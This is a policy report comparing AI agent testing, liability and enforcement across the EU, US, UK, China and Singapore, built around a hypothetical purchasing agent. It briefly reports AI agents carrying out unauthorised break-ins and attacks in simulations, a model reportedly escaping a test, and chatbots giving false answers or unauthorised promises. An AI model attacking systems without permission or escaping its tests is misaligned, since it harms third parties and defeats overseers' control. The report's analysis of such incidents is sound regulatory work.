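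### The EU's power to evaluate models

The AI Office has the clearest legal power to test models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested from the developer isn't enough to judge compliance. It can also investigate a model's systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluations, and can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

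The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, so there is hardly any record to judge them by. The AI Office does not routinely test models before release, and a developer can put a new model on the market without waiting for a test. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

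Most testing before release falls to developers. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two main exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as a similar one whose risks the company has already assessed.
- The company looked for qualified evaluators early enough but couldn't find any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

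The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can test the most advanced models, but a company might also fail to find a qualified tester because it pays badly or offers poor access. Signatories also agree not to release a model whose systemic risks they judge unacceptable. They make that judgment themselves but must explain it to the AI Office. They publish summaries of their model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

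The code does bring agents into model testing, because evaluators are supposed to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including similar tools and supporting software. If the American developer expects customers to build purchasing agents, it should therefore test its model with tools for placing orders. Those tests would still use typical tools rather than the ones the Dublin company eventually chose.

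The Act requires testing of a finished agent only if it is high-risk. The provider must then test it before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The office agent that ranks job applicants would need these tests, but the purchasing agent would not. The AI Office can supervise an AI system as well as its model when one company developed both. That could cover agents sold by large model developers, but national authorities would supervise the Dublin company.

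### China's filing tests

In China, a company must pass safety tests before it can launch certain services. It can do the required security assessment itself or hire a third party, and officials can then try out the service.

A technical document from February 2024 sets out the usual tests, and most of it became a national standard in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, ranging from content that threatens state power to discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and inaccurate answers. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the service's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The last limit prevents a service from passing by refusing almost everything.

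These tests are unusually precise and have consequences, but they cover only what a service says. An agent could answer every question acceptably and still order ten times too many parts. The Implementation Opinions do call for tests of agents in sensitive sectors, but they leave the methods to later standards.

Third-party certification is mostly voluntary. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, assesses AI products, including agents, against its own criteria. A good result may help a company win customers, but companies generally don't need one to launch a product.

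### Singapore's advice on testing agents

IMDA's framework is the only official document compared here that explains in some detail how a company should test a finished agent. It recommends checking whether the agent completes its task, follows the company's policies and calls the right tools with the right inputs. Testers should examine the whole process, because an agent can reach a correct result in an unacceptable way, such as finding the cheapest supplier by reading a confidential file.

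The framework also advises companies to:

- test agents separately and together, since agents that work well alone may mislead each other,
- use test environments close to the real one, while preventing tests from causing real damage,
- repeat tests with varied data, because an agent may act differently each time,
- introduce the agent gradually and keep monitoring it after launch.

Fixed rules can check whether a tool call contained the right supplier number, but a person or another AI model must judge an email negotiation. Testers should compare the model's judgments with people's before relying on the model.

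Singapore also tried this kind of testing with companies in a 2025 pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One lesson was that companies need to test the steps inside an application as well as its final output. The pilot shows that such tests are feasible, but because the participants volunteered, it doesn't show that most companies would pay for them unless the law required it.

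### The joint exercise on testing agents

Government institutes also tested agents together in 2025, within what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It doesn't list the United States, a founding member of the network.

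Singapore led work on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, with tests in nine languages, including English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Kiswahili. The UK led work on cybersecurity. The institutes tested open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks, and focused on improving agent tests rather than ranking the models.

Their main lessons are about how to test agents. Testers need to read the record of an agent's steps, because a score alone doesn't show whether the agent refused a harmful task or tried it and failed. Settings such as the number of attempts can change the result. People also need to check the work of automated judges, especially in languages other than English. Regulators can hardly accept each other's results until they agree on these methods, though agreement wouldn't by itself make one country's test valid in another.

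The exercise provides limited evidence about real products, because public benchmark tasks are simpler than most companies' systems and developers may have trained their models on some of those tasks. The institutes have continued to work on best practice, and AISI reported on a meeting of the network in Seoul in July 2026.

### Tests for the purchasing agent

None of the government tests described here covers an error like an extra zero in an order. The NSA's benchmarks concern cyber abilities, UK AISI studies severe risks, and China's filing tests concern content. The companies in Dublin and Munich would have to find the fault themselves, and no AI-specific rule in any of the five regimes clearly requires them to test for it. Singapore's advice would probably have led them to run many simulated orders, including awkward ones where a supplier sells bolts in boxes of ten.

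Testing a spending limit is easier than proving that an agent never makes mistakes. If the limit is €40,000 and the agent cannot change it, testers can try orders just below and just above that amount, then several small orders that together exceed it. They can do this in an afternoon without knowing why a model might add an extra zero to an order.

Government tests are more useful in the case of the break-in at the Shenzhen seller. The Dublin company would learn from a result like UK AISI's on supply-chain attacks that the model sometimes attacks other systems without permission, and that the agent needs firm limits on which systems it can contact. The Dublin company can read UK AISI's findings for free but can't read the NSA's, even though the company decides what tools the model gets.

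## Who pays when an agent causes harm

In the purchasing case, the Munich manufacturer would probably have to pay first under any of the legal systems compared here, because it chose to use the agent and is the only party that has a contract with the Singapore supplier. Whether it can pass the loss on to the Dublin company depends mostly on their contract. The EU's new strict liability rules for defective products, which member states must have in place by December 9, 2026, help neither the manufacturer nor the businesses it dealt with, because only individuals can claim compensation under them.

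### Fault, strict liability and contract

Under fault liability, which American and English lawyers call negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Both are hard to prove when an agent is involved, because the evidence is in logs the claimant doesn't have and several companies may each have contributed a little to the harm.

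Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. The main example is product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The claimant still has to prove the defect, which is difficult with software that acts differently each time it runs.

A contract claim is usually the most certain, but it can be brought only against the other party to the contract. Software contracts also tend to cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year.

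Most legal systems make it harder to get compensation for lost money than for injuries. If an agent controlled a machine that broke a worker's arm, the worker might have claims against several companies. A company that loses only money, with no injury or property damage, has suffered "pure economic loss" and often has no claim outside contract. Courts worry that one mistake could otherwise make a defendant liable to an unlimited number of businesses, and they expect businesses to agree among themselves who bears such risks.

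### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal. For example, when a purchasing manager has authority to order parts, those orders bind the employer. If the manager orders more than that authority allows, the employer may still be bound if its own conduct gave the supplier reason to think the manager had authority. An employer also pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully.

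An AI agent fits these rules badly because it isn't a legal person. It can't agree to act for anyone, owes nobody a duty, owns nothing and can't be sued. That undermines employer liability in particular, because an employer pays for an employee's legal wrong, and software with no legal duties can't commit one. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it.

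In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was, in effect, a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

A Chinese court decided the other way. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university and got wrong information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot offered 100,000 yuan if its answer proved wrong. It later admitted the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, where Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The court ruled against Liang, holding that an AI can't express legal intent or serve as a messenger, agent or representative, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the company.

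The Munich manufacturer could not rely on that ruling with much confidence. Nobody had set up the Chinese chatbot to offer compensation, whereas the manufacturer gave its agent an account and assigned it to place orders. Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law also binds a party to a contract it made through an automated system.

### American state law and AB 316

Liability in the United States is mostly a matter of state law. In a negligence case, a jury might well find a company careless for giving an AI purchasing agent no spending limit. A claimant may also use voluntary guidance as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

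Product liability law is less settled, since courts have long disagreed on whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the maker of a chatbot app, but only where the claims concerned the app's design rather than ideas expressed in it. Even a court that treats software as a product will rarely let a business recover purely financial losses under product liability law.

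The law is clearer on contracts. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal act from 2000 that defines "electronic agents" also upholds such contracts, provided the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither act specifies what happens when a program exceeds its instructions. The state act lets an individual cancel some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, such as typing an extra zero into a website, but it doesn't protect a company whose own program makes that mistake.

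California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

AB 316 is therefore narrower than it sounds. It doesn't make anyone strictly liable, and the claimant still has to prove the whole case. In a Californian court, the Dublin company couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could still argue that the manufacturer should have set a limit. Few courts would have accepted the autonomy defence on its own anyway, so the statute's main effect may be to reduce the time spent arguing about it.

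### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a business software company whose hiring platform screens applicants, and says he was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

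Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against Workday to go ahead on the theory that it was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

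Workday denies that its software discriminates. The two rulings only allowed the claims to proceed, and the case does not appear to have reached a final judgment.

The "agent" in *Mobley* is a company, so the case doesn't make software a legal agent. It matters to providers of AI agents because a supplier whose customers delegate a decision to its software may be directly liable to people it has no contract with. But this theory depends on the wording of discrimination statutes and would not make the Dublin company liable for an oversized order.

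### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on what AI agents may do on other companies' systems concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional assistant. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, when a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

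Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the traffic from Comet's assistant in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent law. The assistant worked inside customers' password-protected accounts, and the district court thought it needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'. The court granted a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

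That decision had some support in earlier law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) cites a 2016 case in which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, let Facebook shut out a company whose users had willingly shared their passwords. But Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court put the new injunction on hold within about a week. The court overturned the injunction on August 4.

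The court's argument was short:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person.
2. The assistant is a tool, however advanced it may be.
3. The user's browser contacted Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never did.
4. The user therefore accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and Perplexity did not.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had filed a brief urging the court to reject that reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

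Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). On September 10 the court left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon has lost the injunction but not the lawsuit, which the appeals court sent back to the district court (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

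The ruling still allows other claims. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service as a contract. Losing a contract claim can be expensive. Ropes & Gray notes that LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop a company called hiQ from copying public profiles, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had breached its user agreement.

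The weakest part of the reasoning is that it depends on which computer sends the request. If an agent did the same shopping for the same customer from its provider's servers, the provider might count as having accessed Amazon. Many business agents run that way. A provider that wants to avoid liability under the CFAA now has a reason to send requests from the customer's machine instead. That doesn't make the agent safer, and it makes the customer the one who "accesses" the site.

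### Liability bills in Congress

Of two federal bills from 2025, one would expand AI developers' liability and the other would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. A deployer could also be liable, for example if it substantially modified the system. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the developers' tools, if the developers publish enough about how their models work. Neither bill appears to have become law, nor has the duty of care that senators were negotiating in September 2026.

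### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The revised directive replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If a country misses the deadline for putting it into national law, a claimant there can't invoke the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

The directive's main changes all favour the claimant:

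- Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and so do AI systems. Free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity does not.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that appear after the sale while the product is still under its control, for instance through updates.
- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
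- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it malfunctions obviously in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant has shown that they are likely.

The claimant can also sue the maker of a defective component, so an American developer whose model is part of a European agent could be liable along with the agent's provider. Defendants can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defense. Developers of AI models are likely to rely on it often, because even experts poorly understand how the models work.

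Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work; and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. According to the directive's recitals, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

The directive covers only some of the harms an agent can cause. A family whose personal agent deleted its holiday photographs could claim the cost of recovering them. If the same agent sent the family's savings to the wrong account, the directive would not cover the loss, because it would be purely financial. The Munich manufacturer could not claim under the directive, both because it is a company and because it lost only money.

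### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a second directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. Unlike the product rules, it would have let businesses bring claims.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Several governments doubted that a second directive was needed after the one on product liability, industry groups opposed the proposal, and the Commission was trying to reduce the burden of digital regulation. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who led its work on the proposal, criticised the decision. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

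The proposal would have helped only a little in the purchasing case. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and buying parts isn't a high-risk use. For other systems, a court could have presumed causation only if proving it would be excessively difficult. The proposal also would not have created a right to compensation for economic loss where national law had none.

### The Supreme People's Court Opinion

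China has no general AI statute, so its courts have applied older laws. Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they sometimes reached different results. The Supreme People's Court tried to resolve these differences on September 7, 2026 by issuing a 24-article Opinion on AI disputes, which took effect the same day. It guides lower courts in applying existing statutes and doesn't create new rights.

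Article 3 makes fault the default basis for liability. A defendant is strictly liable, or has to prove that it wasn't at fault, only where a statute says so. To judge fault, courts consider the setting, the system's degree of autonomy, its transparency, its potential risks, the precautions that developers and providers took or could have taken, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. These factors are sensible for agents. For example, a user who gives an agent full access to a company's bank account can foresee much of the harm it could do.

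Article 7 covers AI-generated content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. The provider of the generative AI is liable if it receives a notice with initial evidence and the complainant's identity and then fails to act in time, for example by stopping the output. The court adapted this from the "safe harbour" rule for internet platforms. Si Yanli, an official at the court, explained that providers can't foresee what users will enter or review every result, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026).

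Under China's Civil Code, a platform can be liable even before it receives a notice. It is jointly liable if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that a user was infringing someone's rights. *技术不是“免责牌”* (People's Court Daily, 2026) reports that the court's judicial committee does not rule out applying this rule to AI companies.

Requiring notice works better for harmful content than for harmful actions. A chatbot can stop repeating a false accusation once someone complains, but the seller in Shenzhen would learn of the break-in only after it had happened. In any case, Article 7 covers personal rights, so the general rule of fault applies to the seller's commercial loss.

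Liability is stricter for AI in physical products. According to Sun Haoliang's *规则转译* (2026), AI in a product such as a self-driving car falls under product liability, and courts decide whether it is defective based partly on its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. Generative AI normally stays under fault liability, even in medicine and finance, where providers must take more care. A purchasing agent is much closer to generative AI than to AI in a physical product.

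Driving is the most developed example of shared liability between a person and an automated system. If a defect in a car with driver assistance and a mistake by the driver together cause an accident, the victim can sue both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. The manufacturer pays only if the car was defective, so a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) goes too far in saying that driver, manufacturer and seller "will share the liability" in accidents with such cars. State television's summary, republished by National Business Daily (2026), cites the article of China's Civil Code under which each party pays according to its own responsibility.

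Courts can also order carmakers to hand over complete driving records. In AI cases generally, Sun writes, a court may accept one side's allegation if the other side controls the relevant electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it. This resembles the EU's presumption of defect, but businesses can use it too. It may be the most useful rule in any of these legal systems for a company that has lost money because of someone else's agent.

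Fang Jianzhong (2026), a law professor writing in *Guangming Daily*, thinks the Opinion still gives courts too little guidance on the standard of fault and on how far developers of open and closed models are exempt from liability. In its discussion of intellectual property disputes, the court's newspaper, People's Court Daily, says that people who offer free open-source code and disclose its functions and security risks may escape liability. It is unclear whether that would protect the developer of an open model that someone turned into a harmful agent.

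### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK has no general liability statute for AI. Claimants rely on contract, negligence and a 1987 product liability law, which does not clearly cover software and excludes damage to business property. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, is reviewing the 1987 law. Victims of self-driving car accidents are better protected under a 2018 act. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer generally compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

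Singapore has the most relevant court decision on contracts between programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed them, and the Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with the trader who had profited. The exchange argued that the trades were void because of an obvious mistake. That argument usually succeeds only if the other side knew of the mistake, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted when programs made the trades. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, up to the time of the trades.

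That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules. A purchasing agent built on a language model has no programmer who decided how it should respond to a strange order. If the Singapore supplier also used an agent to accept the €400,000 order, a court might have to ask instead what the staff who set up the agent expected, and they may never have thought about such an order.

### The purchasing case under American, German and Chinese law

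The table applies each law in turn. Which one would govern the case is a separate question.

| Claim | United States | Germany, with EU law | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier against the manufacturer, for the order | Prove a contract; recover the price or the lost profit | The same, unless the manufacturer cancels for mistake; then only wasted costs | The same, unless a court cancels for serious misunderstanding |
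| Manufacturer against the Dublin company, for the overspend | Prove breach of contract; recover the net loss up to any cap | The same, with stricter control of standard terms | Prove breach of contract; recover the foreseeable loss up to any valid cap |
| Seller against the manufacturer or the Dublin company, for the break-in | Prove intentional access, or carelessness and damage; recover repair costs | Prove fault and harm to a protected right; recover repair costs | Prove fault, with help from the court on evidence; recover the proven loss |

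The supplier has the easiest claim, because the order came from the manufacturer's account and the supplier is not bound by the private instructions the manufacturer gave its software. The supplier's main difficulty is the size of the order. If the manufacturer normally buys €40,000 of parts, an American court might find that the supplier had reason to know of the mistake and refuse to enforce the excess.

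Under German law, the outcome depends more on how the mistake arose. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let an online seller cancel the sale of a laptop because software had changed the price from €2,650 to €245 on its way to the website. Suppose the agent decided to spend €40,000 but entered €400,000 in the order form. The manufacturer could argue that this was the same kind of error, cancel promptly and compensate the supplier for costs it had incurred in good faith. If the agent misjudged how many parts the factory needed, the order matched what the agent had planned, and a German court would probably hold the manufacturer to it. The agent's log could therefore help the manufacturer avoid the extra €360,000 by showing that the error occurred when the agent filled in the form.

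The manufacturer may lose less than the price of the extra parts, since it can use or resell them. If it resells them for €300,000, it has lost €60,000. To recover that sum from the Dublin company, it would have to show that the agent did not work as promised. If the contract capped liability at a yearly fee of, say, €10,000, the manufacturer could recover at most a sixth of its loss. German courts review standard terms between businesses more strictly than American courts do, so a German court might not enforce the cap.

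A claim against the American developer looks much weaker. The developer has no contract with the manufacturer, and American and German law generally do not make a careless company pay for a stranger's pure economic loss. The Chinese rule on fault does not expressly exclude such loss, but Chinese courts are cautious about compensating it, and the developer would point out that it chose neither the tools nor the spending limit.

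For the break-in, the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggests that the manufacturer accessed the seller's system if the agent worked through a computer in Munich, but that the agent provider might have accessed it if the agent ran on servers in Dublin. The CFAA requires intent, which neither company had, so the seller in Shenzhen could be left with a negligence claim.

The seller would then argue that the risk was foreseeable. If the agent ran on GPT-6 Astra and the provider had not limited which systems it could contact, UK AISI's finding that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations would be good evidence for the seller. The provider could still dispute foreseeability under AB 316.

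The stricter EU rule doesn't help any of these companies because it excludes business losses. The usual justification is that companies can protect themselves by contract. That reasoning fits the manufacturer, which chose its software supplier and could have bargained or bought insurance, but not the seller in Shenzhen, which had no dealings with the companies behind the agent. There is a good case for extending the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions to businesses in the seller's position, even if strict liability stays limited to individuals.

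### Proposals for reform

The most radical proposal is to make AI agents legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter. An agent owns nothing, so a company could shift liability to an agent that can't compensate victims. Lawmakers could require each agent to have capital or insurance to cover those claims, but they could impose the same requirement on the company without making the agent a legal person.

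Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would not treat AI systems as legal persons, but would apply ideas from the law of human agents. Because software has no intentions, they would judge its conduct by an objective standard and hold the people and companies who use it responsible for the risks. A deployer could then be liable for an order that no reasonable buyer would place, even without proof that anyone had supervised the agent badly. However, there is no agreement on what a reasonable AI agent would do. An agent might make fewer mistakes than a human buyer but much stranger ones, and it is unclear whether a court should compare it with a person or with other software. This makes close cases hard to decide, but not clear ones such as break-ins or orders ten times too large.

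Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes strict liability for developers of advanced systems. He also wants punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a system could have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, since a bankrupt company can't compensate its victims. The argument is strong for disasters but much weaker for office work, where the deployer sets permissions and can prevent most losses more cheaply than the developer. A developer that had to pay for every customer's badly configured agent would also raise its prices for careful customers.

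A Chinese proposal, *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, would reform product liability law instead. It would cover some intangible AI output, introduce a presumption of causation, and restrict the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, partly by making companies keep monitoring their products. It also distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one, which matters when a court decides whether the user's own conduct broke the causal link. The presumption of causation could be unfair to a small agent provider, which may have no more insight into the developer's model than the claimant.

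Osmond and Jego argue that the AI Act's split between provider and deployer, which all of these approaches have to deal with in some form, leaves unclear who is liable when a company turns someone else's open model into an agent. The criticism is partly misplaced, because the AI Act mainly sets regulatory duties and leaves compensation to other laws. The Product Liability Directive addresses companies that substantially modify a product, but only for the harms it covers. Those harms don't include business losses, so the criticism holds for them.

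Bertolini (2025), in a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, suggests avoiding the division by having the law name one operator who is strictly liable to the victim and could then recover the money from the others in the chain. This would spare the seller in Shenzhen from working out which of three companies was at fault, much as the British rule on self-driving cars spares accident victims. But the proposal is limited to high-risk systems, which would exclude the purchasing agent. It would also depend on insurance, which may be hard to get. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026.

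## Who can punish a breach, and who has

No regulator in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China or Singapore appears to have fined a company for something its AI agent did on its own. The European Commission has the strongest powers over model developers, but it gained them only on August 2, 2026 and has mainly used them to ask questions. American officials have a longer enforcement record, mostly against companies that misled people about their products. The harshest step any of these governments has taken against a frontier model is the export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and that order was not based on an AI law.

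### Powers on paper

| Enforcer | Can it demand documents? | Can it order changes or a withdrawal? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office (general-purpose models) | Yes | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| National authorities in the EU (most AI systems) | Yes | Yes | 7% or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
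| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Yes, by settlement, its own order or a court's | Usually nothing for a first deception; about $53,000 for each breach of an order or rule |
| Attorneys general of California and New York (frontier developers) | Yes, under their general powers | Only through a court | $1 million per violation; in New York, from 2027, $3 million for later ones |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Yes, including suspension of a service | Depends on the statute; 5% of turnover or 50 million yuan for serious misuse of personal data |
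| UK Competition and Markets Authority (consumer law) | Yes | Yes | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Yes | Yes | 4% of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher |
| Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission | Yes | Yes | 10% of turnover in Singapore or S$1 million, whichever is higher |

Only the EU and the two American states get their powers from laws on AI. The other agencies would have to show that an agent's provider or deployer broke a general consumer or data rule. Singapore's framework for agents and Japan's AI act have no penalties of their own. South Korea's AI act allows fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government has suspended them.

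The FTC cannot fine companies for most first offences, but its orders can cost them more than a fine would. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition algorithms that it had developed with users' photos. A developer that had to delete an AI model would lose everything it had spent on training it.

The AI Office can request information, then evaluate the model, and then issue an order to the developer. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the office usually holds a structured dialogue before issuing such an order. The developer can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

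### The maximum fine for a $30 billion company

*Article 101*, from the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, caps fines for model developers at 3% of turnover or €15 million. If the American model developer in the purchasing case has $30 billion in yearly revenue, all of it counted as turnover, 3% is $900 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

California's SB 53 allows penalties of at most $1 million per violation, which the company earns in under 18 minutes. California would have to prove 900 violations to reach the EU's ceiling. New York would have to prove 301, because its maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill by Senators Schatz and Warner would allow up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A violation that lasted a year could then cost about $91 million, but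 Warner failed to get the bill through the Senate in September.

The €15 million figure matters only for model developers with turnover below €500 million. A developer with €20 million in turnover could in theory be fined three quarters of that amount. For small companies that sell AI systems, the AI Act instead caps fines at the lower of the two amounts. If the Dublin company had the same turnover and didn't tell people they were dealing with an AI, its maximum fine would be €600,000.

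The size of an actual fine can't be predicted from these ceilings. Before fining a developer, the Commission must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the developer can respond to the preliminary findings. In setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the developer made, including those in the Code of Practice, and it must keep the fine proportionate. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. SB 53 also ties the penalty to the severity of the violation.

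Penalties under other laws have varied widely. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, less than 2% of the maximum. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC order, about 9% of its revenue from the previous year. The law then allowed only about $42,500 per violation, but the FTC could count violations across a huge number of users. California will find it harder to count many violations of SB 53, because they mostly concern a few documents that each company publishes.

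The chance of a fine also matters. A company that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the full $900 million has an expected cost of $900,000, which is less than a single $1 million penalty in California that it is sure to pay. The EU's high maximum fine will therefore have little effect on developers who don't believe the Commission would impose it.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 recipients. The requests went out from August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on them on August 26. The Commission confirmed them on September 1 without naming the companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*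 (2026) reported. Several reports mistakenly date the requests to September 1, which is when the Commission announced them.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two sets of requests, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Cornelißen reports that most went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties to evaluate models, reduce risks and report incidents. The requests come before any formal investigation, so they don't mean the Commission suspected all 30 companies of breaking the law.

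The letters are titled "Simple request for information". Under the Digital Omnibus, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, though it can be fined for a false answer. The provision on fines for model developers makes no such distinction, and it lets the Commission fine a developer up to the full 3% for failing to comply with a request or giving incomplete information.

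In October the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

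Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He also said the AI Act was "fully enforced", which is an exaggeration, since the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined a model developer or ordered one to withdraw a model.

The European Commission defends this gradual approach, calling technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and saying it may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. This is sensible for a new regulator that still has much to learn from the companies. But outsiders can't see what the companies agree to in these dialogues, so it is hard to know whether the dialogues change anything.

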